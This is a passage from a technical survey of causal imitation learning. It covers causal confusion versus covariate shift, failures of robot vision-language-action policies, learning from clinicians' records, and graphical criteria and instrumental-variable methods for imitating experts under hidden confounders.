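Expert queries are the right way to select inputs for a model of the expert's choices. Trial episodes select the inputs that earn reward, and these may differ from the ones the expert used. If an operator always checks a gauge that has no bearing on the task, selection by reward will tend to drop the gauge. That is fine for a learner that only has to perform well, but it gives a wrong account of how the operator decides. The evidence for expert queries comes from two small tasks in which the experts were trained networks, which can answer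 any number of questions about any state.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute this diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that these failures are a form of covariate shift, in which the policy's inputs in use differ from those in training. They point out that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully observed. Because nothing is hidden, P(a | s) equals P(a | do(s)). A sufficiently flexible cloned policy would then converge on the expert's, given unlimited data that cover every state.

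On their account, the damage comes from feedback. A policy that brakes by mistake finds at the next step that it was just braking, which in the demonstrations nearly always preceded more braking, so it carries on. The remedy depends on two conditions:

| Regime | Can the learner's policy class represent the expert? | Did the expert visit the states the learner will reach? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
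| Easy | yes | not essential | more demonstrations and ordinary cloning |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, at least occasionally | stored demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | repeated queries to the expert |

In the middle regime, cloning's shortfall can grow in proportion to T·C·ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate on the demonstrations, and C bounds how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert did. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of algorithms that run the learner in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then correct the training loss for the difference between those states and the expert's. This removes the factor C without further help from the expert. They also found that plain cloning gives excellent results on the benchmarks then in common use, all of which they place in the easy regime.

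If they are right, someone with a confused policy should collect more data or buy simulator time, and doesn't need to search for causes. Their account fits the 1,000-frame example quite well. The first frame of each braking episode shows a pedestrian and no light, so a good network would learn to look for pedestrians if it had enough of these frames.

But the argument depends heavily on the data covering every state. If the light came on in the same frame as the brake, no recording, however long, would separate the two rules. Such gaps are common because experts avoid strange situations. They also matter more for a causal model than for a cloned policy, because counterfactual questions combine values that don't occur together in the recordings, such as this state with a different goal. Rules that agree on all the data can give different answers to those questions. So even if Spencer and colleagues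 have the better name for the problem, a model of the expert still has to identify the correct causes. They do accept that an unrecorded common cause would make a cloned policy fail even with unlimited data.

### Robot policies in 2026

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They are trained on much larger datasets than any available in 2019, but the problem remains.

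*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three of these models (π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5) on simulated tasks. People demonstrated each task a few times, and software adapted the demonstrations to new arrangements of objects. In one task the robot packs a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries. When a test episode began with only one burger and the same instruction, the models skipped the burger and went straight for the fries.

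They had learned to treat one remaining burger as a sign that the first subgoal was complete. The number of burgers and the progress of the order always changed together in the training data, so the data could not show which one the operator was responding to. Varying the starting number of burgers would have separated the two.

The same task also tested new sequences. After training on "burger, then fries" and "burger, then drink", the models succeeded in 40% to 75% of trials on those sequences. When the instruction was "fries, then drink", success fell to 5% for π0.5, 15% for GR00T-N1.6 and 0% for Being-H0.5. The models tended to reach for the burger because every training sequence had begun with it.

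π0.5 made similar mistakes on a physical robot arm after training on 100 human demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. With the second fruit missing, it packed the first and then grasped at the air where the second should have been. With the first fruit already in the basket, it often froze. The tests used positions that the arm could already reach, so clumsiness is an unlikely explanation. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* puts part of the blame on small models and low-resolution images, which would need a different fix from better-chosen demonstrations.

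Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show the split between choosing and moving more clearly in *What Matters, When?*. They trained a smaller policy without language input on 100 scripted demonstrations per task. The tasks were to move an object to a container whose position was either fixed or random. In clean scenes, the policy succeeded 98.5% of the time when the position was fixed and 99.7% when it was random. After they added objects and containers that resembled the right ones, success fell to 39.5% and 14.0%, respectively.

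They then measured each stage separately. With three extra objects of the target's colour, the policy picked the right object only 39.2% of the time. When it did, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. So the motor skill was intact, but the policy was applying it to the wrong object. Pasting synthetic look-alikes into the training images raised success to 100% on the first task and 64% on the second. This remedy requires someone to know beforehand which features are irrelevant.

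A policy can also neglect the goal. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, trained π0.5 on about 100 demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks, such as moving a tennis ball between plates. It succeeded in 71.0% of trials in familiar scenes and 23.5% in unfamiliar ones. Their correction also computes the movement the policy would make with the instruction hidden, and strengthens whatever the instruction adds to it. Together with a similar correction to the network's internal features, this raised success to 90.8% and 75.8%. The counterfactual concerns the policy, not the expert. The unfamiliar scenes included changes such as a chequered background, so some of the original drop may be due to sensitivity to visual changes rather than neglect of the instruction.

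In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a case where the misleading input was the robot policy's own action. They add a small correction network to a fixed policy and train it on the difference between the policy's output and what a human operator did after taking over. In a simulated task of attaching a soft pad to a target, the correction raised the success rate from 57.5% to 95.0%. When the correction network also received the fixed policy's action as an input, success fell to 40.0%, lower than with no correction.

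Guo and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A correction network that sees the fixed policy's action can cancel it out, which turns the task into cloning the operator from scratch. That is hard with a small network and a few takeovers. The theorem allows the network to be any function of its inputs, though, and a powerful enough network could work out the fixed policy's action from the images even if it weren't given that action. In practice, reconstructing the action is harder than copying it from an input. They also list earlier cases of causal confusion and note that each has needed its own fix, apart from the general but demanding remedy of repeatedly asking the expert.

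### Asking people what mattered

Human experts can often just tell us what they were paying attention to. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, built a system around this idea. Their running example is a robot that has to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl always stood beside the cup during the demonstrations, "go to the cup" and "go to the spot beside the bowl" fit the data equally well, and so does any weighted average of the two. More demonstrations with the same arrangement won't help. The person knows the answer, and the system collects it like this:

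1. Before demonstrating, the person sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, and the camera tracks their positions.
2. During the demonstration, the person says what they are doing or looking at, for example the light on the coffee machine. A vision model finds the objects that the person has marked or named, and the software blacks out the rest of the image.
3. In the first phase of training, one network compresses the masked images into a few features, and another learns to predict the person's actions from them. Some of the features have to reproduce the marker positions. The others can hold anything that helps with the prediction, such as whether a light is on.
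4. In the second phase, a new network learns to extract the same features from the unmasked images. The software has painted the markers out of these, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

Dai and colleagues first tested this in simulation, with demonstrations from a trained policy or an experienced person. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, their system almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. In another task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and slide a door if it was off. This task is closer to a pure high-level decision, and ordinary cloning also did well on it.

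For the tests on a physical arm, an experienced person gave 10 or 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks, with misleading correlations deliberately included. In the cooking task, the robot had to scoop if a pan contained meat and stir if it contained vegetables. In the demonstrations, a tomato can was always nearby when the pan held vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it held meat. In the tests, the irrelevant objects were placed at random. In all four tasks, the system had a higher success rate than the two alternatives, one based on object detection and one on language.

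Marking and talking take time that could go into more demonstrations, so a user study with ten people gave each method the same time. In five minutes, participants produced about 11 ordinary demonstrations of placing a cup under a coffee machine, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data and tested it in nine arrangements, repeating the process three times. The success rate was above 77% with markers and speech, and about 40% with ordinary cloning.

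This is some of the best evidence in the area because the demonstrators were people and the comparison accounted for their time. But some of the advantage may come from having simpler images to learn from, rather than from finding the right causes. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned robot failed to pick it up in 48% of the tests, compared with 15% for the other robot. Training with the wrong objects marked would help separate the two explanations.

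The method also assumes that people know what they are responding to. This is reasonable for a task with a cup and a coffee machine, where anyone can see what matters, but less so for a surgeon or a rally driver, who may act on cues they have never put into words.

### Inferring how clinicians weigh outcomes

Doctors may not be able to say exactly how much tumour shrinkage justifies a given level of side effects, but their choices carry information about it. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) explain decisions in terms of the predicted results of each option rather than the raw inputs. Their algorithm learns from records of patients' measurements and treatments over time, and can't try out treatments of its own.

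They model the clinician as maximising a reward that is a weighted sum of predicted outcomes:

R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h].

Here h is the patient's history up to that point, a is a treatment, and Y(a) is the set of outcomes at the next time step under that treatment. The weights w describe the clinician's priorities. If the outcomes are tumour volume and side effects, both weights should be negative, and a weight on tumour volume that is larger in magnitude means more aggressive treatment.

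Suppose that treating a patient would lead to a tumour volume of 2 and side effects of 5, while waiting would lead to 4 and 1. A clinician with weights of −0.5 and −0.5 scores treatment at −3.5 and waiting at −2.5, and so waits. One with weights of −0.75 on the tumour and −0.25 on side effects scores them at −2.75 and −3.25, and treats. Each recorded choice thus narrows down the weights. (The full method adds up rewards over the whole course of treatment, with later ones counting for less.)

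Fitting the model has two stages. The first is to learn to predict the outcomes of each treatment, including treatments the patient didn't receive. Ordinary supervised learning gives biased predictions because the patient's history is a confounder, like age in the earlier clinic example. Bica and colleagues correct for this with existing methods that either reweight the records or learn a representation of patients that is balanced across treatments.

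The second stage is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Starting from a random policy, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Use the outcome model to estimate the total outcomes that the current policy would produce.
2. Adjust the weights according to how these totals differ from the clinicians'.
3. Find the best policy for the new weights.

The method stops when the policy's totals are close to the clinicians'. Bica and colleagues call the predicted outcomes counterfactuals, but they are averages over patients with the same history. They therefore predict the effects of interventions, which doesn't require inferring an individual patient's noise (abduction).

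The experiments used simulated and real medical data, and Bica and colleagues report that the method recovered accurate and interpretable descriptions of behaviour. Only the simulations can test whether the weights are right, because the true weights are unknown for the real data. A follow-up, *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021), replaces the weighted sum with a sum of curves, one for each feature. This can represent, for example, a clinician who ignores side effects until they become severe.

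A clinician has good reason to consider how a patient responded to the last drug, so leaving out the history would remove a real cause of the clinician's decision. Although a car's recent path misled the cloned policy in the driving experiments, it would therefore be a mistake to always withhold the past from the learner.

The weights also depend on the outcome model. Bica and colleagues assume only that clinicians behave as if they calculated these quantities. If a clinician rarely prescribes a drug because they underestimate how well it works, the method may infer that they care little about the tumour, when the real cause is their belief about the drug. The two explanations predict different behaviour after the clinician reads a new trial of the drug.

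Predicting the outcomes of untried treatments also requires assumptions. Every treatment must have some chance of being chosen at each step, so records from a clinician who follows a strict protocol are of little use. The records must also contain everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This is hard to achieve with a hospital database, because doctors can respond to things it may not record, such as how ill a patient looks.

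## When the expert knew something the learner cannot see

Suppose doctors prescribe a stronger drug to patients who look ill, but the records include only test results and prescriptions, not how patients looked. A learner can work out from these records how often doctors prescribe the drug for given test results. It also needs to know how patients would fare if it prescribed the drug at the same rates. Patients who look ill may also recover more slowly, in which case the learner can't predict those outcomes from the records.

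*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an example with drones that film motorway traffic. The drones record each car's speed and position but not its tail lights, which the driver behind can see. In the simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1, and the driver always takes the action that earns a reward of 1. The correct action depends partly on the tail light ahead. Whatever the speeds and positions, the light is on half the time, so the recordings show the driver taking each action half the time. A learner that reproduces these frequencies exactly earns only 0.5 on average. More recordings wouldn't help, because the learner already has the frequencies right.

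### What it takes to match the expert

Demonstrations seldom include a reward, so the learner usually can't measure how well it is doing. Zhang and colleagues therefore set it a more modest aim, which is to do as well as the expert, however well that is. They call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can calculate from the observed data a policy π for which

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every structural causal model that has the given graph and produces those data. The right-hand side is the distribution of the reward y when the expert acts, and the left-hand side is its distribution when the learner does. The word "every" makes this a strict requirement. The learner can't tell which of the models it is in, so it needs one policy that works in all of them.

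A version of the backdoor criterion, a standard test in causal inference, checks whether a task is imitable. Let X be the expert's action and Y the reward.

1. Delete the arrows that leave X.
2. Among the variables that the learner can observe before acting, look for a set Z that blocks every remaining path between X and Y. Z may be empty.
3. If there is such a set, clone the expert with Z as the only input, so that π(x | z) = P(x | z).

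The paths that remain after the first step are the "back-door" paths, which link the action to the reward other than through the action's effects. A set of variables that blocks them all is an adjustment set.

To see why this works, we can write the two reward distributions side by side, summing over all values of x and z:

- expert: P(y) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)
- learner: P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

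The first factors are equal because z is determined before the action, and the second are equal because the learner cloned them. The third are equal if Z blocks the back-door paths, because then, among cases with the same z, the expert's choice of x is associated with the reward only through x's effect on it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved the converse, that the task is not imitable if no adjustment set exists. In the tail-light example, the path X ← L → Y runs through the light L, which the drones didn't record, and no other variable can block it.

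A hidden cause does not harm imitation if it affects only the expert's choice. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect the reward, cloning from speeds and positions would be enough. The noise u in m = f(s, g, u) is also harmless when it represents only a habit.

The learner can also make up for a missing sense with a different one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who looks ahead and listens for horns from behind and from the side. The learner has no microphone, but with cameras all round the car it can see the traffic that determines whether a horn sounds, and so match the driver exactly. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

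### A lamp the learner should ignore

Giving the learner an extra recorded variable can make it perform worse, even if it copies the expert's frequencies perfectly. Suppose two hidden coins, U₁ and U₂, each land on 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expert sees the first coin and plays its value, so X = U₁. The reward is 1 if X differs from U₂ and 0 otherwise. Before playing, the learner can see a lamp, W, which lights up (W = 1) only if both coins are 1.

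1. **The expert's reward.** The expert wins whenever the two coins differ, which is half the time, and so earns 0.50.
2. **Cloning with the lamp.** When the lamp is on, the expert always plays 1. When it is off, the coins are (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and the expert plays 1 in only the last of these. The clone therefore always plays 1 when the lamp is on, and plays 1 with probability 1/3 when it is off.
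3. **What this clone earns.** The lamp is on a quarter of the time. U₂ is then 1, the clone plays 1, and it earns nothing. When the lamp is off, U₂ is 1 with probability 1/3 and the clone plays 1 with probability 1/3, independently. They differ with probability (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9. Overall the clone earns 3/4 × 4/9 = 0.33.
4. **Cloning without the lamp.** This clone plays 1 half the time regardless of the coins, so it differs from U₂ half the time and earns 0.50.

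| Coins (U₁, U₂) | Lamp | Expert's reward | Average reward, clone with lamp | Average reward, clone without lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | off | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | off | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | off | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | on | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The loss comes from when the lamp is off. The coins can't both be 1 then, so they differ two times out of three, and the expert benefits because it plays one of those coins. The clone plays 1 as often as the expert does, but it draws its move at random, independently of the second coin.

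We can read the same result off the graph. Once we delete the arrow from X to Y, a single path remains:

X ← U₁ → W ← U₂ → Y

The lamp is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on the lamp. The empty set therefore passes the test, and {W} fails.

Testing on held-out demonstrations would wrongly favor using the lamp, because the best guess of the expert's move is right 75% of the time with the lamp and 50% of the time without it. A learner that always plays its best guess earns 0.25, even less than the random clone.

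The error can also help the learner. If the reward were for matching U₂, the clone with the lamp would get 0.67 and the expert 0.50. But the learner doesn't know the reward, so it can't rely on this.

The learner also could not tell from the records that it should ignore the lamp; it would need the graph for that. Suppose instead that the expert saw only the lamp, always played 1 when it was on, and played 1 a third of the time when it was off. The records of lamps and moves would be the same, but the lamp would now be a cause of the expert's choice, so the learner would need to use it.

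Zhang and colleagues tested the same structure on a motorway example. The lamp's role is taken by the braking of a car on the left, which depends on the hidden tail light and on the weather. The weather also affects the reward. They measured how far each of two learners' reward distributions was from the expert's by adding up the absolute differences in probability. The total was 0.0018 for a learner that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the car on the left. The trajectories came from human drivers in real traffic, but the researchers altered the example to fit their graph and class the data as synthetic, so the experiment is a check on the mathematics and isn't evidence about what drivers respond to.

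Even when an expert is imitable, the clone may not make the same decisions. The clone that ignores the lamp earns as much as the expert but makes the same move only half the time, which would be a poor result for a model of the expert's decisions. To determine what this expert would have chosen under a different goal, we need the counterfactual to be identifiable, which takes further assumptions.

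### Several decisions in a row

Most experts make more than one decision, and something hidden can make those decisions depend on each other. Kumor and colleagues illustrate this with two more hidden coins, U₁ and U₂. The expert's first move is X₁ = U₁. A signal Z then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second move is X₂ = Z. The reward is 1 if X₁, X₂ and U₂ include an even number of ones. The expert always succeeds. With coins (0, 1), for instance, the three values are 0, 1 and 1.

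The learner can see the signal, so it can copy the second move perfectly. But it has to guess the first move, and the signal can't help it make up for a wrong guess, because the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever U₂ is. The learner therefore earns 0.5 under any policy. An older criterion, which researchers use to work out the effect of a series of treatments, wrongly classifies this case as one where the learner can imitate the expert.

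Kumor and colleagues' own criterion starts from the last decision and works backwards:

1. Choose a set of observations for the last action, and check it as for a single action.
2. Change the graph to show the learner taking that action. Delete the arrows into the action, and draw new ones from the observations chosen for it.
3. In the changed graph, check the action before. It passes if some set of earlier observations blocks its back-door paths, or if it no longer has any effect on the reward.
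4. Repeat until the first action.

In the coin example, the second move passes, but the first fails because the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y is open and the learner hasn't seen Z when it makes that move.

The second way of passing in step 3 allows a later action to make an earlier mistake harmless. Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two exits is closed, moves into the lane for the open one, and then takes whichever exit the lane leads to. A learner without a radio may well pick the wrong lane. But if a sign before the exits shows which one is closed, and there is still time to change lanes, the learner can follow the sign. It must then ignore the lane it is in, even though the driver used the lane to choose the exit. If the sign came after the exits, the learner would have no way to match the driver.

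The observations chosen for one action affect whether the earlier actions pass, so searching every combination would quickly become unmanageable. Kumor and colleagues found an algorithm that searches for passing sets in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the graph. They also proved that if no sets pass, the task is not imitable.

To compare ways of choosing inputs, they cloned experts in 10,000 random models for each of four graphs and measured the gap between the learner's average reward and the expert's:

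| What the graph shows | Sets from the sequential criterion | Observed causes of the expert's action | Everything observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded variable is misleading | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| The learner needs a variable the expert didn't use | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| A later action can repair an earlier one | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Not imitable | no set exists | 0.19% | 0.19% |

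The gaps are small because they are averages over random models, few of which hurt the learner's performance as much as the coin examples do. The second row is surprising because the learner may need a variable that the expert never looked at, such as the rear camera view in the example with the horns. This can happen when some causes of the expert's choice are hidden. When the records contain everything the expert used, the learner should stick to those causes.

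### When no adjustment set exists

Failing the test means the graph alone doesn't guarantee a match. The learner may still succeed using the actual numbers in the data, more detailed knowledge of when the expert used the hidden information, or some knowledge of the reward.

The first option relies on what Zhang and colleagues call a surrogate, an observed result through which the action has its whole effect on the reward. For example, if a company's prices affect profit only through sales, a learner whose prices lead to the same distribution of sales as the expert's will also match the expert's distribution of profit, even if nobody recorded the profit. For this to work, the learner must be able to predict from the records how its policy would affect sales, and some policy must produce the expert's distribution of sales. Whether such a policy exists depends on the probabilities in the data,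 so there may be one for one company but not for another with the same causal graph.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem in which the action determines an image of a handwritten 0 or 1, which then influences the surrogate. The reward distribution under their method differed from the expert's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for a learner that copied how often the expert took each action. Because their method trains the learner to match the expert's results, the learner won't necessarily make the same choices as the expert.

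The second option is to use independences that hold only in certain circumstances. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driver who adjusts to a speed limit that the recordings don't contain. The limit also affects how good a given speed is, so it is a hidden confounder. In heavy traffic, the driver's speed doesn't depend on the limit, because the car can't go that fast. If we label the arrow from limit to speed "absent in heavy traffic", we get one graph for heavy traffic and another for light traffic, and can test each for imitability. The heavy-traffic graph passes and the light-traffic graph fails, so the task as a whole is not imitable, but the learner could still match the driver in heavy traffic.

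This extra knowledge makes the feasibility question much harder. A single d-separation test is enough without it, but the number of graphs to check can now double with every yes-or-no context variable. Jamshidi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is imitable is then NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Passing the test in every context is always necessary, and it is also sufficient if the context variables have no causes in the graph apart from each other. In that case the learner clones a separate policy for each context and uses whichever one applies.

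A few contexts may be enough in practice. In random graphs with up to hundreds of variables, adding three context variables considerably raised the share of imitable tasks. Jamshidi and colleagues also combined contexts with surrogates in a synthetic pricing problem, where hidden demand influences the company's prices except during a recession. The expert earned 1.367 on average and their method 1.358, while two simple forms of cloning earned 1.194 and 1.193. As with the other methods, someone has to supply the graph, but here they must also specify the circumstances in which each arrow disappears. Only some of these can be learned from data.

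The third option, knowledge of the reward, would help in the lamp example. A learner that knew the rules of the game would play 0 when the lamp was on and win every time. When the lamp was off, it would play 1 and win two times out of three. This would earn 0.75 overall, more than the expert's 0.50. The lamp gives useful information about the second coin, but cloning uses the lamp to guess the first coin instead.

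*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory from cloning to inverse reinforcement learning, with new graphical conditions. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, knowing the mathematical form of the reward can let a learner find a policy that consistently does better than the expert. But a learner that does better by using information differently is no longer a model of how the expert chose.

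All of this requires a causal graph, which may not always be available, as Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They instead rely on partial identification, which uses the data to put limits on a quantity that the data can't determine exactly. They propose two algorithms based on GAIL whose policies are guaranteed to achieve the expert's performance. Methods based on instruments, such as the one in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025), don't need a full graph either, but they make stronger assumptions about the hidden causes.

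### Longer tasks

The examples so far have a few variables and one or two decisions. A simulated robot may act a thousand times or more in an episode, so applying the sequential criterion requires searching a graph with thousands of nodes. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) report that this took 4.1 hours for an episode of 2,000 steps. The adjustment sets also grow with every step, which makes the learner's inputs unwieldy.

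They use a sliding window, assuming that no influence, hidden or observed, spans more than k steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They solve the problem exactly for a short episode of k + 1 steps, then reuse the answer throughout the full episode. This takes seconds, and they proved that the resulting sets satisfy the sequential criterion if both assumptions hold.

The k-step limit has to cover chains of hidden causes as well as single arrows. Tagor and colleagues construct a graph in which every arrow spans one step, but a one-step window fails because a series of hidden common causes links the steps.

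The first assumption suits physical disturbances such as gusts of wind, whose effects soon fade, but it suits high-level decisions less well. A driver's unrecorded destination influences every turn until the end of the journey, and no short window can capture that. Tagor and colleagues list persistent hidden goals among the cases that violate the assumption.

They tested the window on two simulated robots that navigate mazes. One is the ant from the earlier example of causal confusion, with its hidden wind and unreliable compass. The expert can see which way its body is facing, while the learner has only the compass. The graph contains the path X ← orientation → compass ← wind → Y, so the compass is in the same position as the lamp. The other robot is a humanoid that has to cope with hidden ground tremors. The expert knows its own velocity, and the learner has a vibration sensor instead.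 The causal methods leave out the compass and the vibration sensor.

Choosing the right inputs still leaves the question of how to train. Causal behavioural cloning is ordinary cloning restricted to the adjustment sets. Causal GAIL similarly restricts what the policy and discriminator see. Tagor and colleagues added two methods that learn a Q-function, which estimates how much total reward will follow from taking an action in a given situation:

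- Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for every step in the expert's demonstrations and 0 for every step the learner takes itself. It then applies standard reinforcement learning to a mixture of the two, which draws the learner back towards situations that the expert visited.
- Causal IQ-Learn has no fixed reward. It treats Q(z, x) − γV(z′) as the reward for a step, where V(z′) is the estimated value of the next situation and γ is a factor slightly below 1. Training raises this implied reward on the expert's steps, with a penalty that stops it from growing without limit.

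Both methods train by acting in the environment, but they can reuse old experience, whereas GAIL needs new attempts each time. The causal and non-causal versions of each of the four methods have the same settings and differ only in their inputs. The non-causal version receives everything the learner can observe.

The table gives success rates in percent, together with the average length of the expert's successful runs.

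| Task | Steps | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best non-causal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 301 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 648 | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 976 | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 1,463 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

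On the first three tasks, causal cloning reached 88.9%, 71.2% and 30.8% of the expert's success rate, and causal GAIL reached 84.6%, 13.1% and 0%. Cloning suffered from compounding errors. In the large maze, the ant followed the expert's route at first, then drifted into places the demonstrations didn't cover. GAIL struggled because the learner has to reach the later parts of the maze before it can learn anything about them from the discriminator.

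The two new methods achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate on average over the four tasks, but the results varied considerably. In the medium humanoid maze, Causal SQIL reached 73% of the expert's rate and Causal IQ-Learn reached 57%. The last row of the table is little use for judging any of the methods, because the expert itself hardly ever succeeded.

The zeros in the final column are partly due to Tagor and colleagues changing how the wind behaved between training and testing. As long as the wind stayed the same, the non-causal methods did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, because the compass does carry information about direction. Nobody would therefore notice the problem during training. In the lamp example, by contrast, the clone loses even if nothing changes.

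Tagor and colleagues then varied how strongly the wind disturbs the compass. At 15% of full strength in the medium maze, GAIL succeeded 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. At 50%, its success rate with the compass fell to 40.0%, and the non-causal versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn never succeeded. In the large maze, the compass hurt performance even at 15%. The best method using it succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 51.8% for Causal SQIL. Leaving out a misleading variable can therefore lower the success rate, and whether to do so depends on how much the hidden cause is likely to change.

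These experiments also bear on Spencer and colleagues' argument that imitation fails mostly because of covariate shift, and that training on the right mix of states fixes it. Tagor and colleagues give a one-step example with no such shift. An expert has to choose between an exposed route, which works only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which works three times out of four. It is windy a quarter of the time during the demonstrations, so the two routes are equally good, and the expert takes whichever it is facing. The learner can't see which way it is facing but has a compass that the wind reverses. If it always picks the expert's most likely choice, it follows the compass.

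In the original weather, the learner with the compass succeeds 69% of the time and the expert 75%. When the wind blows three-quarters of the time, their rates fall to 40% and 58%. A clone that ignores the compass and copies how often the expert takes each route matches the expert in both conditions. Tagor and colleagues proved that weighting some states more than others can't fix the learner with the compass, because it already makes the best possible guess in every state, so changing the weights doesn't change its policy. The drifting ant shows that choosing the right inputs doesn't prevent errors from compounding either.

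In the maze experiments, the direction the ant is facing affects both the expert's action and where the ant ends up, but the learner can't observe it. The task therefore isn't strictly imitable, as Tagor and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem provides no guarantee. They argue that the remaining variables carry enough information for a good approximation, and the success rates support this for these mazes.

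The experts in the mazes were neural networks, trained first by cloning and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers knew the causal graph because they had built the environments. With a human expert, somebody has to draw the graph, including arrows from unrecorded causes. If they overlook an arrow from a hidden cause to the person's choice, a set of inputs may satisfy the criterion and still mislead the learner.

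## Using instruments and repeated observation against hidden causes

When no adjustment set exists, a learner may still recover how the expert responds to the state if the hidden cause behaves regularly over time. For example, a gust of wind dies down, and an icy road stays icy for the whole journey. The sliding window in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* also relied on influences that fade, but only to speed up the search for adjustment sets.

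A pilot might try to fly a quadcopter in a straight line while the wind keeps pushing it left. In the recordings, the craft is left of the line and still heading left, so a clone learns to turn left when it is on the left. When the clone flies in the same wind, the wind adds to this turn, and the clone swerves further than the pilot did.

Persistent noise causes the same problem in a model of choices such as m = f(s, g, u). Abduction relied on u being independent of the state s. But if an expert aims short all morning, u has already affected where the expert is standing at the next choice. Ordinary regression of m on s and g then gives the wrong f, and every value of u we infer from it is wrong too.

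### How an instrument works

Let S be the state, A the recorded action and U a hidden disturbance that affects both:

S = Z + U
A = 2S + U

Z is some other influence on the state. Z and U are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The expert's true response to the state is 2.

Ordinary regression estimates the response as Cov(S, A) / Var(S). The variance of S is 2 and its covariance with A is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the estimate is 2.5. This estimate correctly predicts A in the recordings. When we see S = 2 there, U averages 1 and A averages 5. But if we placed the expert at S = 2 ourselves, U would average 0 and A would average 4.

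Z lets us recover the 2 because it is an instrument, which means that it meets three conditions:

- Z is related to S.
- Z is independent of U.
- Z affects A only through S.

When Z rises by 1, S rises by 1 and A rises by 2, while U stays the same on average. The estimate is Cov(Z, A) / Cov(Z, S) = 2 / 1 = 2. Two-stage least squares gives the same answer by predicting S from Z and then regressing A on the predictions.

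An instrument that barely affects the state makes the estimate sensitive to chance correlations. If Z and U happen to have a covariance of 0.05 in a finite dataset, the estimate becomes 2.05, which is a small error. If the state were S = 0.1Z + U, the same covariance would give an estimate of 2.33.

### Past states as instruments

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, brought this technique from econometrics into imitation learning. In their model, each disturbance affects two actions in a row:

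aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

Here π(sₜ) is the action the expert intended. The disturbance uₜ₋₁ affects aₜ directly, and it affects the state sₜ because it was also part of the previous action. The earlier state sₜ₋₁ can serve as Z because it helps predict sₜ but is independent of uₜ₋₁, which came after it.

They give two algorithms. DoubIL needs a simulator:

1. Clone the expert in the ordinary way. This policy reproduces the effects of the disturbance.
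2. From each recorded state, let the clone act with fresh noise, and use the simulator to generate several possible next states.
3. Train a second policy so that its average action over those simulated states matches the action that the expert took next in the recording.

The simulated states don't share a disturbance with the recorded action, which removes the bias. The averaging in step 3 is essential. In their summary of the algorithm, Swamy and colleagues describe the step as ordinary imitation on pairs of simulated states and recorded actions, which would give a response of 1 in the example with Z and U. However, the loss they derive does average over simulated states, and their experiments use four or eight of them for each average.

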